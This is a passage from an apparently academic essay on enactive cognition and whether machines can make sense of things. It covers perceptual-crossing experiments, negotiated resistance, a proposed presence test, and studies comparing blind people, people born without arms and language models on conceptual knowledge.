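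If Lenay is right, this matters for sense-making, because a danger is something that hasn't happened yet, and an organism can treat something as dangerous only if unrealised possibilities are somehow present to it. Lenay complains that enactivists have moved from "being a stake" to "having a stake" without explanation. A bacterium's survival depends on whether it finds sugar, but it doesn't follow that any alternatives are present to the bacterium. He concludes that even individual sense-making does not exist before interaction with others. This would give De Loor and colleagues a reason they lacked for why a machine would need to interact with others to make sense of its world.

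The proposal relies heavily on other perceivers. Chicks less than a day old avoid the deep side of a visual cliff, though they have had very little time to learn about distance through anyone's attention. Lenay can answer that they respond to depth without experiencing it as he describes, since he is trying to explain the experience and not just the response. But then the theory applies to a much narrower range of creatures than sense-making was supposed to, and it is hard to test on any that can't describe their experience.

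Lenay's mathematical objection also applies to his own solution. The chance that another person will respond varies with one's position, and that relation is also a curve, which someone could trace with the same mouse without feeling that anybody was there. If a lawful relation between action and sensation can't by itself produce the experience of distance, it is unclear why a lawful relation between position and attention should. Lenay supports his idea with experiments in which two people meet through a minimal device, but these experiments test how people find and follow each other more directly than how someone comes to experience a cup as over there.

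### Resistance and invariants compared

Philipona and colleagues' equation for their simulated rat, *S* = φ(*M*, *E*), helps show what resistance adds to an invariant. It gives the sensation *S* that results from a movement *M* in surroundings *E*. An agent can learn invariants of φ by moving at random, as the simulated arm did. Nothing resisted the arm, because it wasn't trying to produce any particular sensation. If an agent is trying to produce a particular sensation, *S*\*, some movements will succeed and others will fail. Resistance is the gap between *S*\* and the sensation the agent gets, together with how that gap changes as the agent tries different movements.

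For walls, crates and doors, then, resistance is largely the same fact as an invariant, seen by an agent whose action has failed. The player who can't push the crate up the ramp and the program that has learned how crates behave on ramps are dealing with the same φ. Resistance adds only *S*\*, which the crate doesn't supply. The same is true when no force is involved. A child who walks towards the moon finds that it stays the same size, which frustrates her only because she wanted a closer look.

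Failure is still useful for learning. Of the countless regularities an agent could study, it directs the agent to those that bear on what it is doing. This offers a partial answer to Dreyfus's question about which facts are relevant. Failure differs from prediction error, which also drives learning, because an agent can fail in a way it fully expected. Someone who has locked herself out knows that the door won't open, but it still resists her.

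De Loor and colleagues can therefore keep their premise about virtual reality, because users bring aims that a virtual door can frustrate, but a machine would still need an *S*\* of its own.

Opposition from another agent is the one kind that doesn't reduce so easily to a single agent's invariants. When a person holds a door shut, the surroundings *E* include someone with her own aim, who adjusts to each new push. A regularity the pushing agent has just found may stop holding because that agent has begun to rely on it. This never happens with the crate on the ramp, however often the player comes back.

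## Negotiated resistance: meaning made between two agents

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step to the other side and block each other again. Each has found a regularity in the other's movements, but it fails as soon as both rely on it. Neither wants to stay there, but the encounter continues for another step or two. Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, use the example to explain how an interaction can take a course that neither participant chose.

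The idea goes back to a 2007 paper by Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who introduced the term participatory sense-making for agents creating meaning through interaction that neither could create alone. They define a social interaction by two conditions. The agents must jointly regulate their coupling, and the coupling must in turn affect how they regulate it, so that it tends to sustain itself. Each agent must also remain autonomous, though the interaction may widen or narrow what it can do. If one agent lost its autonomy, the interaction would no longer be social, because the other would be using it as a tool.

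Although an adult who picks up a baby does nearly all the lifting, the baby prepares by adjusting its body as the adult reaches for it. Fantasia and colleagues cite observations that babies relax again if the adult doesn't pick them up. Outstretched arms mean something to the baby because the baby and the adult have completed the movement together before.

The corridor is a weaker example of shared meaning. Two delivery robots that dodged to a random side could block each other in the same way, and nobody would say they had made sense of anything together. De Jaegher and Di Paolo can exclude the robots because their definition requires both parties to be autonomous in the enactive sense, as networks of processes that keep themselves going under precarious conditions. This requirement is awkward for De Loor and colleagues, who draw on the 2007 paper to argue that a person's participation will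 enable both the person and the machine to create meaning, because it excludes any machine that does not sustain itself in this way.

### What negotiation would require

Tango dancing fits the idea of negotiated resistance, which De Loor and colleagues left undefined. Partners keep some tension in their arms. If the follower's arms go limp, the leader's push moves only her arms. If her arms are rigid, he can't turn her. With moderate tension, each can feel what the other is about to do and respond. After an evening together, they have adjusted to each other's habits and can start from there the following week.

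In this model, two parties negotiate only if each party's behaviour changes the other's, neither simply yields or dictates, and some of the changes last.

A dancer can practise in front of a mirror, but her reflection only follows her and never does anything she has to adapt to. With a video of a tango lesson, she has to make all the adjustments herself, because the teacher on the screen steps forward whether or not she has moved out of the way. Much the same is true of a heavy wardrobe in the middle of the floor. Two magnets held with their north poles together push back on each other, and neither gives way entirely. But the encounter leaves no trace once they are separated, so a second meeting will go exactly like the first.

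An observer can check all three requirements without knowing whether either party cares about the outcome. This makes it easier for a machine to satisfy the fourth premise of De Loor and colleagues, that a machine could negotiate its resistance with a user's. It also means that a machine could do so without making sense of anything.

### Two people on a line

A recording of a person moves just as a person does, so a partner and a recording are hard to tell apart by behaviour alone. Infants can do it in some circumstances. In studies by Colwyn Trevarthen and others, mothers and babies saw each other over video. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) notes that babies become extremely distressed when the video delays the mother's responses by 30 seconds, so that she smiles and talks as before but no longer in answer to the baby.

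These studies inspired an experiment with adults, according to *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* (2017). Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published the experiment in 2009 as *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Researchers now call the method perceptual crossing. Lenay and Stewart describe the set-up and results in detail in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012).

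Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each used a mouse to move along a line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a circle. Whenever a player's position coincided with an object, pins pressed against a finger of the player's free hand. The pins were either up or down, so every object felt the same. There were three to find, each four pixels wide:

- **The partner's avatar.** When the two players crossed, both felt it.
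- **A moving copy.** It stayed 50 pixels to the right of the partner and made all the same movements. A player who touched it felt the pins, but the partner felt nothing.
- **A fixed object.** Each player had one that the other could not feel.

The players knew there was a moving object, but not that it copied their partner. They had to click whenever they judged that they had met the other person. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) compares touching the avatar to making eye contact with someone, and touching the copy to looking at someone who is looking away.

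Lenay and Stewart traced each click to whatever had caused the touches in the two seconds before it.

| | Partner's avatar | Moving copy | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, but the players also touched their partner far more often than the copy. Per touch, they were at least as likely to click on the copy as on the partner. They could distinguish their partner from the fixed object but not from the partner's copy.

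The sorting resulted from how the participants interacted. People exploring by touch tend to turn back when they feel something, to find it again. Suppose Alice and Bob each move toward the other at 100 pixels a second and turn back 0.2 seconds after a touch. If they cross at position 300, Alice is at 320 and Bob is at 280 when they turn, so they cross at 300 again and keep crossing.

Suppose instead that Alice crosses Bob's copy at 300. She turns back at 320 as before. Bob is 50 pixels away from his copy and has felt nothing, so he keeps moving and the copy moves with him. The copy is at 280 when Alice turns, and it moves away as fast as she follows, so the gap stays at 40 pixels until Bob changes direction for some other reason.

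Players therefore lose contact with the copy and stay in contact with the partner without having to recognise either. Lenay and Stewart write that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds". They found that people were likely to click when something they could not locate exactly had touched them many times. On their account, another subject is something that resists being located exactly but stays around. This describes well how an agent's opposition differs from a wall's resistance, although the copy also fits the description when the partner happens to be moving back and forth around something else.

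Critics of the experiment replied that the players' minds had done very little. According to Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, the objection is that automatic clicks at regular or random moments would have produced much the same result. This is slightly unfair, because clicks that simply followed the touches would have landed on the fixed object 33 per cent of the time, instead of the actual 11 per cent. But the critics are right about the more important distinction, between the partner and other moving things. The partner accounted for 78 per cent of the touches from moving things and only 74 per cent of the clicks on them.

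Lenay and Stewart then tested whether people could learn to identify their partner from the interaction. They gave each object its own sound, a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell, and asked 20 people after each two-minute session which sound belonged to their partner. In the first two sessions, the moving object copied the partner live. In the last two, it replayed the partner's earlier movements. People identified the partner correctly 65 per cent of the time in the first session and 85 per cent in the last, and did no worse with the recording than with the live copy.

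Froese and colleagues point out that the players could have succeeded by noticing which of the two moving sounds they heard more often. They would still have learned this from the interaction, because the interaction made one sound more frequent, but they would not have needed to perceive the other person as responding to them.

### When the players help each other

Froese and colleagues suspected that the players in the original experiment had failed because each was working alone. They told 17 pairs that they were teams in a tournament and should help each other. Each team played 15 one-minute trials, and each player could click once per trial. The team gained a point if the click was on the partner and lost one if it was not. The players received no feedback on their clicks until the experiment ended.

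The median player was right 92 per cent of the time. Touches from the partner led to a click 1.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.65 per cent for the copy and 0.20 per cent for the fixed object. The players could now tell the partner from the copy to some extent, which nobody had managed by touch alone in the original experiment.

The interaction still accounted for most of the players' accuracy. Of roughly 39,700 touches, 73 per cent came from the partner, so clicks that followed the touches blindly would have been right 73 per cent of the time. If the players had avoided the fixed object as well as they did but chosen blindly between partner and copy, they would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. They were actually right on 88 per cent of all clicks with an identifiable target. The newly found ability to distinguish a person from a copy therefore made a difference to about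 22 of 382 clicks.

Partners also tended to succeed together. Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials, and only one did in 76. If their successes had been independent, the expected numbers would have been about 112 and 114. Some of this difference could arise because some teams were better than others, as the best scored 27 points and the worst lost one. Differences between teams do not as easily explain why, when both players were right, they most often clicked within two seconds of each other, although neither could sense the other's click.

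Froese and colleagues measured how well the players took turns in the ten seconds before a click. Let *C*₁ be the time during which the first player moved while the second paused, *C*₂ the time during which the second moved while the first paused, and *T* the whole period. Then

*turn-taking* = 4*C*₁*C*₂ / *T*²

If each player moves for five seconds while the other waits, the result is (4 × 5 × 5) / 100 = 1. If only one player moves, the result is 0. If one moves alone for three seconds and the other for two, it is 0.24, close to the average of 0.23 before clicks in trials where both players were right. The average was 0.14 before a correct click that the partner didn't match, and 0.11 before a wrong click.

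The measure comes close to the second requirement of negotiation, because a player who only follows or only leads scores badly. Some pairs also seem to have met the third requirement by developing their own ways of signalling over the 15 trials.

After each click, the players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players were right and 2.75 when only one was. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) similarly reports that clearer experience was associated with mutual recognition but not with one-sided recognition.

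Froese and colleagues take these results to show that an interaction can be part of social cognition itself, and not just a cause of it. The evidence doesn't settle this. When a bad telephone line improves, the two speakers also understand each other better, and both notice the improvement at about the same time, but few would conclude that the line is part of their understanding. An enactivist can answer that a telephone line only carries what each speaker has already decided to say, whereas the players' turn-taking did not exist until both took part. This is a fair reply about the turn-taking, but it leaves open whether the players' awareness of each other consists in the turn-taking or results from it.

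The meaning the players made was also very limited. They could establish that they were both there, but nothing on the line could serve as a topic, so they could not refer to anything else. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (2016) extended the method to an object that both people could perceive. Other researchers have continued to develop the technique, and *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* (2024) describes equipment for studying what happens in two people's brains as they meet in this way.

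### Two programs on the same line

If turning back after a touch is enough to keep two players together, two very simple programs should be able to do it. Alice and Bob, described above, are such programs, and they would keep meeting forever without either one searching for another player.

Earlier researchers had evolved simulated agents for perceptual crossing by selecting those that stayed close to the other agent, or that clicked when close to it. The agents got better at finding each other over the generations. Fernando and colleagues object that this method requires a way to identify the other agent in advance. They wanted agents that would come to prefer a partner without anyone telling them when they had found one.

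Their agents could step left, step right or stay still on a small circle, and learned by reinforcement. The first reward was a form of curiosity. Each agent had a network that predicted, with confidence *p*, whether the next moment would bring a touch. A correct prediction earned the agent 1 − *p*, and a wrong one earned *p*ⁿ, where *n* sets how steeply the reward rises with confidence. With *n* = 2, an agent that was 90 per cent confident would earn 0.1 for being right and 0.81 for being wrong. The reward therefore drew the agents towards situations that they expected to understand but that still surprised them.

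A partner ought to be ideal for a curious agent, since it stays around but resists exact prediction. However, curiosity alone did not make the agents prefer each other to the copies and fixed objects. If this result holds more widely, Lenay and Stewart's description of another subject explains how to recognise one, but not why anyone would want to stay with one.

Other rewards did lead the agents to give priority to interacting with each other. In one version, agents earned rewards for imitating and for being imitated. In another, they earned rewards when their actions were related to the touches they later received, and when the touches they received were related to their later actions. Each agent worked this out from its own experience, without access to the other's internal states. The agents could also cooperate on tasks in which only one of them received an outside reward and that reward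 depended on what the other did.

The second of these rewards is almost the second requirement of negotiation written as a formula, because an agent does best when it both influences its partner and is influenced in return. The researchers trained the two agents together, so each one's lasting habits also came to depend on the other's. Programs can therefore meet all three requirements, at least when they interact with other programs.

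The paper calls the motive a drive to be understood. The word "drive" suits the human motive that the researchers hope to explain, but the agents have it only because someone wrote the reward. They resemble the curiosity-driven learners that Rafiee and Sutton discuss in this respect. The agents also learn too slowly to be a live partner for a person, since they improved over many episodes of 100 steps each.

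### The presence test

De Loor and colleagues suggested a "presence test" for judging machines that interact with people through movement. They suggested it could do for enaction-based AI what Alan Turing's test did for computational AI. In the test Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the presence test, a person interacts with the machine by acting and sensing, and the machine does well if she feels its presence, which it conveys by resisting her actions.

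One clear advantage of the test over Turing's is that it requires no deception. A user can know that she is dealing with a machine and still report whether it feels as if something is there with her.

It is much less specific than Turing's, however. Turing predicted that by the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying a machine after five minutes of questioning. De Loor and colleagues set no task, time limit, comparison or pass mark.

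The perceptual crossing experiments suggest how far one could trust the result. In the tournament, players who had clicked on the wrong thing rated the clarity of their partner's presence at 2.89 on average. Players who had clicked correctly, but whose partners had not, rated it at 2.75. The mistaken players thus felt another person about as clearly as those who were right. The opposite error also occurred. One player clicked correctly 11 times out of 11 and took turns better than average, but reported no experience of the partner at all each time.

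Felt presence is therefore an unreliable sign of a responsive partner, but on average it is a better sign that two parties are coordinating. A more useful presence test would also measure coordination, for example with the turn-taking formula, and compare the machine with a person, a recording and a copy. If people felt the machine to be present no more often than a recording of a person, its ability to respond would have added nothing to its felt presence.

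### A play with an avatar

The Brest group tried out some of these ideas on stage with Dérézo, a theatre company from the same city. *Il était Xn fois* ("Once upon Xn time") opened in 2009, and the company performed it in public three times. De Loor and colleagues described it in their 2014 paper.

In the first part, held online, actresses talked by video with an internet user, who learned only at the end where to go for the second part. On stage, an actress performed among three large screens. One camera followed a light pen and turned its movements into drawings on the screens. Another tracked the colour of her hair and hands, so that the position of her head and hands could set off sounds and change their speed or volume. She also wore a motion-capture suit that controlled an avatar, her "double". While she performed, the director introduced disturbances and changes, and at one point the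 avatar became independent of her.

The paper says that the actress learns from the machines and that they "learn in return". But its technical account describes cameras, a suit, software and a director, with no component that learned. The small neural network that moved an entity through a three-dimensional space was a separate demonstration, which the group hoped artists would use later. For much of the play, the avatar largely mirrored the actress, and a person behind the scenes caused the disturbances.

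De Loor and colleagues present the play as showing how meaning arises when a person and a system interact, but they report no measurements of this. The paper includes no ratings of presence from the actress or the audience, no comparison with an avatar that did not respond, and no record of what anyone took the performance to mean. It documents a collaboration that both sides found useful and shows that artists can stage the idea of a machine that stops obeying, but it provides no evidence that a machine negotiated anything.

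### Drawing with a program

More recent systems let people make things together with a program that responds. *AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025) describes a system of the same name that shares a canvas with its user. It analyses the lines she draws and adds lines, sketches or images of its own. She can draw at the same time or wait her turn, and her up or down votes on its contributions affect what it does later. The system also records the interaction automatically, including when she is drawing and when she is changing tools or making requests.

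Davis and Rafner studied ten sessions with one expert artist, five abstract and five representational. They found significant differences in how the interaction and collaboration developed in the two kinds of session, which matched what they saw of how the artist worked. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements reflect real differences between the sessions. But an artist would probably work differently on a portrait and an abstract pattern with any partner, or with none. To find out what the program's responses contributed, one would have to compare the program with a version that ignored the artist's lines.

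The program meets the requirements of negotiation to some degree. Its additions change what the user draws next, her lines change what it adds, and her votes have lasting effects. It is weakest at resisting her, because it has no goal of its own for the picture to weigh against her votes. The more closely it follows those votes, the more it reflects her own preferences back to her after a delay.

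In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) concludes from work of this kind that researchers should take interaction as their main unit of analysis. Davis argues that creativity, meaning and adaptive intelligence emerge as people and AI systems respond to each other over time. Researchers usually look for intelligence inside a model and measure it by the model's output, but a finished drawing, for example, doesn't show who had which idea, or how an accident in the third minute became the subject of the picture.

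Kartasheva takes a more restrictive view in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, a short conference abstract with preliminary results. She distinguishes five levels of sense-making: biological, sensorimotor, participatory, linguistic and existential. She places human–AI interaction at the sensorimotor level because loops of action and perception link the two sides. She does not consider it participatory sense-making "in the strong sense", because the AI lacks the autonomy of a living system.

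The sensorimotor label suits the drawing program better than it suits a chatbot. Someone who types a question and reads the answer is moving and sensing, but her finger movements have little to do with what she learns. Her exchange with the chatbot is almost entirely in language, so if it belongs at any of Kartasheva's levels, one might expect it to be the linguistic one. Kartasheva's negative claim is sounder, because it follows directly from De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of social interaction.

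Davis and Kartasheva disagree less than they seem to, because a drawing can get its meaning during an interaction and still mean something to only one of the two participants.

### Whether the person supplies the meaning

Perhaps people only project meaning onto responsive machines, as they readily do onto things that don't respond at all. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a box. Almost everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or rescued one another. A user's impression that a machine is resisting her on purpose is therefore weak evidence that it is.

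In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such impressions when control of a character changes. Twenty-four people in headsets each held four interviews with virtual characters, asking the same five questions every time. Beforehand, they were told whether a person or a computer controlled the character, and this was always true at the start. In two of the interviews, however, control switched from computer to person or from person to computer between the second and third answers.

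The researchers found no evidence that people changed their minds about who was in control. When they watched a recording afterwards, knowing that a switch was possible, their judgements still largely followed what they had heard at the beginning. But their feelings about the character did depend on its behaviour. They generally found it more likeable, and felt more strongly that they were with someone, when a person had controlled it for longer and towards the end.

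The result gives some support to the projection objection, since a sentence spoken before the interview outweighed everything the character did. But the test was easy for a machine to pass, because the "computer" replayed answers recorded by the same experimenter who spoke live in the other parts, and participants were not allowed to ask follow-up questions. They had little chance to find out whether anyone was responding to them, which is what players in perceptual crossing try to do. Projection from prior belief also can't explain why the characters' likeability and presence varied with who actually controlled them.

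The choice of question therefore matters a great deal in the presence test. People asked who is there may repeat what they have been told. If they are asked instead how strongly they feel that someone is there, their answer may reflect the machine's behaviour, even if they cannot say what in that behaviour produced the feeling.

A 2008 paper by Marieke Rohde and John Stewart offered De Loor and colleagues a reply to the projection objection. Philosophers often distinguish genuine autonomy from autonomy that observers merely ascribe. Rohde and Stewart proposed replacing this distinction with a hypothesis about judgements. In the words De Loor and colleagues quote, a judgement based on knowledge of the mechanism behind some behaviour "will be more stable than a naïve judgment based only on observation". This suggests explaining to people how the machine works and seeing what they still believe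 about it.

This is an improvement on asking people for their first impressions, but it has to be about judgements rather than feelings, because feelings often persist no matter how much people know. People's hearts sped up at the edge of the virtual pit although they knew the floor was solid, and viewers who know that someone drew Heider and Simmel's triangles still see the big one as a bully. A user who still feels a machine's presence after an engineer has explained it to her may only be in the same position.

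Suppose a woman spends ten minutes on the line with a program that only turns back 0.2 seconds after each touch, and she reports that somebody was looking for her. If she then reads the program, she will probably withdraw the remark, because the rule would have had the same effect whether or not there was anyone to find. Now suppose her partner was a faster-learning version of the agents that Fernando and colleagues trained. She reads that it earned rewards for influencing her and for letting her influence it, and that she has changed its habits. She can still say that the two of them adjusted to each other, because the program did work that way.

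So the fourth premise stands up well to the projection objection. Anyone with a recording of the interaction can check whether a machine gives way, holds out and changes permanently, because these are facts about its behaviour. Nobody has yet shown a machine doing all this with a person as De Loor and colleagues imagined, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it would be impossible. The objection weakens their next step, the inference that the machine would be making sense of things. The woman, knowing that her partner earned rewards for mutual influence, could still reasonably wonder whether the interaction had meant anything to it.

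A judgement can be stable and still be wrong. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that the babies' nervous systems were too immature to feel pain. They believed they understood the mechanism, and dismissed the crying and struggling as reflexes. What people conclude from a mechanism depends on which mechanisms they think matter. An autopoietic enactivist and a functionalist could read the same program line by line, agree on everything it does, and each remain certain that the other was wrong about whether it understood.

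## What "comparable to human understanding" could mean, and the evidence

An autopoietic enactivist and a functionalist may be asking different questions when they disagree about whether a program understood something. The 2009 argument by De Loor and colleagues has the same problem, because they wrote that a machine's sense-making would be "comparable" to a human's without saying in what respect.

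Someone who understands the word "ice" can predict that an ice cube will melt on a radiator. She thinks of ice as more like snow than glass, although it often looks more like glass. She has put it in drinks and slipped on it. Ice on her front steps is bad for her because she could fall and break a hip. When she picks ice up, it feels cold. A machine could match her in some of these respects but not others.

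| Sense of "comparable" | What the two would share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | What they can do | Give both the same tasks |
| Relations among concepts | Which things they treat as similar | Compare their ratings or groupings |
| Contact with things | How their concepts connect to the world | Trace the history of sensing, acting and hearsay |
| Norms of their own | Having things go well or badly for them | Find out what each has to lose |
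| Lived experience | There being something it is like to be them | No agreed test |

A system can have any one of these without the next. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but doesn't connect multiplication with the area of a carpet. A language model trained only on text can place orange between red and yellow without ever having received visual input. The Roomba's sensors respond to real drops, but the robot has no standard of its own by which falling would be bad. A bacterium arguably has such a standard, but few people think running out of sugar feels like anything to it.

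### Competence without a body

By late 2026, AI systems without bodies had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is no longer plausible that a system must move around in the world before it can reason well about abstract matters.

George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that mathematical ideas grow out of bodily experience. On their account, people understand sets as containers and numbers as places along a path. They may be right about where the ideas came from, but a model that learned mathematics from human writing could have inherited the results of that experience without having any of its own. If so, someone needed a body to develop the idea, but not everyone who later uses it needs one.

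Rafiee and Sutton argue that video generators are competent only while the world keeps behaving like their data. That may be true of video generators, but not of everything that learns from records, since nobody had written down the new proofs for a machine to copy. Like a model that runs and corrects its own code, a system that tests its steps with a proof checker does more than observe, though its "world" consists of formulas.

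We can infer little from a correct proof about the concepts used to produce it. One topologist may picture a rubber sheet while another works mainly with algebra, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof from either. The same competence can therefore depend on quite different relations among concepts.

Competence also does not show that a system has norms of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues describe the problem of meaning as how to build agents that are the source of their own values, and they treat it as equivalent to the problem of telling what is relevant. Theorem proving shows that these problems are different. A prover must be good at finding what is relevant, because it has to pick out a few useful facts from an enormous number of true ones. But people chose the theorem and made proving it the goal.

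### What blind people know about appearance

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" referred to their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people blind from birth know about the appearance of animals, most of which they have never touched. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They then correlated how often each group had put the same two animals in one pile, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

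| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst on colour, which sighted people describe briefly and in the same words. If they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

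This way of reasoning leads to some errors. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most mammals do. But the same reasoning can also be more accurate than eyesight. Most of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most of the sighted said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white. But someone can know what colour is without knowing an animal's colour. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind person who said that polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The answer is wrong, but the person clearly knew that colour belongs to an animal's surface and affects how much it warms up in the sun. They understood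 colour better than Locke thought a blind person could, and better than someone who had only memorised "polar bears are white".

Blind people even share some associations that seem to depend on seeing. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judged red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

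Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar two objects were. This was true even of those who correctly said that bananas are yellow. They could answer a question about a banana's colour as well as sighted people could, but they relied less on colour to organise their concepts.

People can also judge things differently without their brains being organised in wholly different ways. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about which birds are alike than about which places are alike, but that parts of the blind participants' brains showed the same specialisation for living things found in sighted people.

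### Recognising actions one has never performed

Watching someone play the guitar activates some of the brain areas that the watcher would use to play one. According to motor simulation theories, this covert imitation is how people understand what others are doing. Someone born without arms can't imitate a guitarist's hand movements, even covertly, so if these theories are right, she should have difficulty recognising those movements.

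In eight experiments, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, 2016) found that, despite some variation, people born with missing or very short arms perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people. They even made the same mistake of seeing a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, which many researchers had taken as a sign of motor simulation.

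The two researchers later tested three more people and partly changed their minds. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023) describes three tests with a group of eight. In one, participants watched clips of an actress miming an action such as cutting with scissors. The first clip lasted a third of a second, and each new clip was a little longer, until the participants could name the action. People born without typical arms needed about 4.3 clips, and the comparison group needed 4.7.

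In a harder test, participants saw the actor only as 12 moving dots of light at the main joints. The comparison group typically recognised 14 of 20 arm actions and 17 of 20 others, such as walking backwards. Seven of the people born without typical arms, all of whom had legs, recognised 18 of the other actions but only 10 of the arm actions. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in an ordinary video of someone miming them. Experience of moving one's own arms therefore seems to help people recognise arm actions when there is little to see.

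One of the eight participants had working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, and several had partial hands or arms, so movements they had made themselves may have helped them recognise the mimed actions. But the three participants with no arms or hands each recognised all 20 mimed actions in the ordinary videos.

Brain scans support this. Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Organization of the Hand Action Observation Network*, found that the brain network that responds to other people's hand actions was intact in people born without upper limbs. So people don't need to have performed an action to recognise it in normal conditions.

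### Other experience and a shared language

These findings refute the claim that understanding something requires the sensorimotor experience specific to it, at least if understanding means competence or similar relations among concepts. They don't refute the weaker claim that understanding requires some sensorimotor experience. A blind woman has felt the shape of a cat and the warmth of sunlight. A man without arms has gripped things with his feet and has watched others use their hands all his life. Both have also learned a language from people who see and grasp.

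Some evidence suggests that blind people's concepts draw on the experience they have. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared how blind and sighted people expressed words in silent gestures. The blind participants gestured less often for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up and use.

Similar performance can also have different causes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people blind from birth, the part of the brain that normally processes vision responds to language. They may therefore have extra resources for learning from what people say. Their success shows that sight isn't necessary, but sighted people may still use it.

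Testing whether the other bodily experience is essential would require a learner with a language and no body. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which its makers want to be colourful, and an instruction manual, in which colour would be a distraction.

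The estimates of individual sighted people correlated with those of a larger sighted group at 0.72 on average, and those of individual blind people at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 on average with those of individuals in either group. Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book, and the size of this effect did not differ reliably among them. Blind participants often explained the extra colours by the makers' aims, saying for instance that bright colours catch a child's attention.

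When Hauptman and colleagues looked at the difference in colourfulness within each pair, GPT-4 resembled the blind participants (0.60) more than the sighted ones (0.23, too low to rule out chance). This would be expected if GPT-4 and the blind participants had both learned about colour from language, but the comparison is rough because there were only 30 pairs.

So a learner with no body can acquire much of what blind people know about colour. It is still an important objection that blind people have other bodily experience, but this experience seems to matter more for how people learn than for what a system can learn in principle. A child needs far less language than a model does. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training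 text. The people who wrote that text had bodies, so the experiment does not show that a community without bodies could develop such a language.

Hauptman and colleagues also asked for reasons. A sighted participant explained that instruction manuals are not usually very colourful "from my experience". GPT-4's explanation for the same item began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. The phrase is common in the writing it learned from, so such remarks are poor evidence of lived experience, even when they resemble what people say.

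### How language models rate words

Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison, using about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six covered how much people experience something through a given sense, and five covered how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body, such as the foot or the mouth. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

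People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers asked whether a model matched individual people less closely than people matched one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did.

| | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 scales | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| The other three models together | 9 of 21 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 15 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how the words were arranged relative to one another, a method called representational similarity analysis. Each word becomes a point whose coordinates are its ratings, and the distance between two points measures how different the words are. Suppose that someone rates smell and taste from 0 to 5 and gives pasta (3, 5), noodles (3, 4) and roses (5, 0). Pasta is then 1 unit from noodles and

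√((5 − 3)² + (0 − 5)²) ≈ 5.4

units from roses. If a model's distances between words rise and fall with a person's, the two have similar relations among concepts.

In this comparison, the models were again closest to people on the non-sensorimotor scales. The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the sensory scales but much worse on the motor scales. Google's models did about equally poorly on both.

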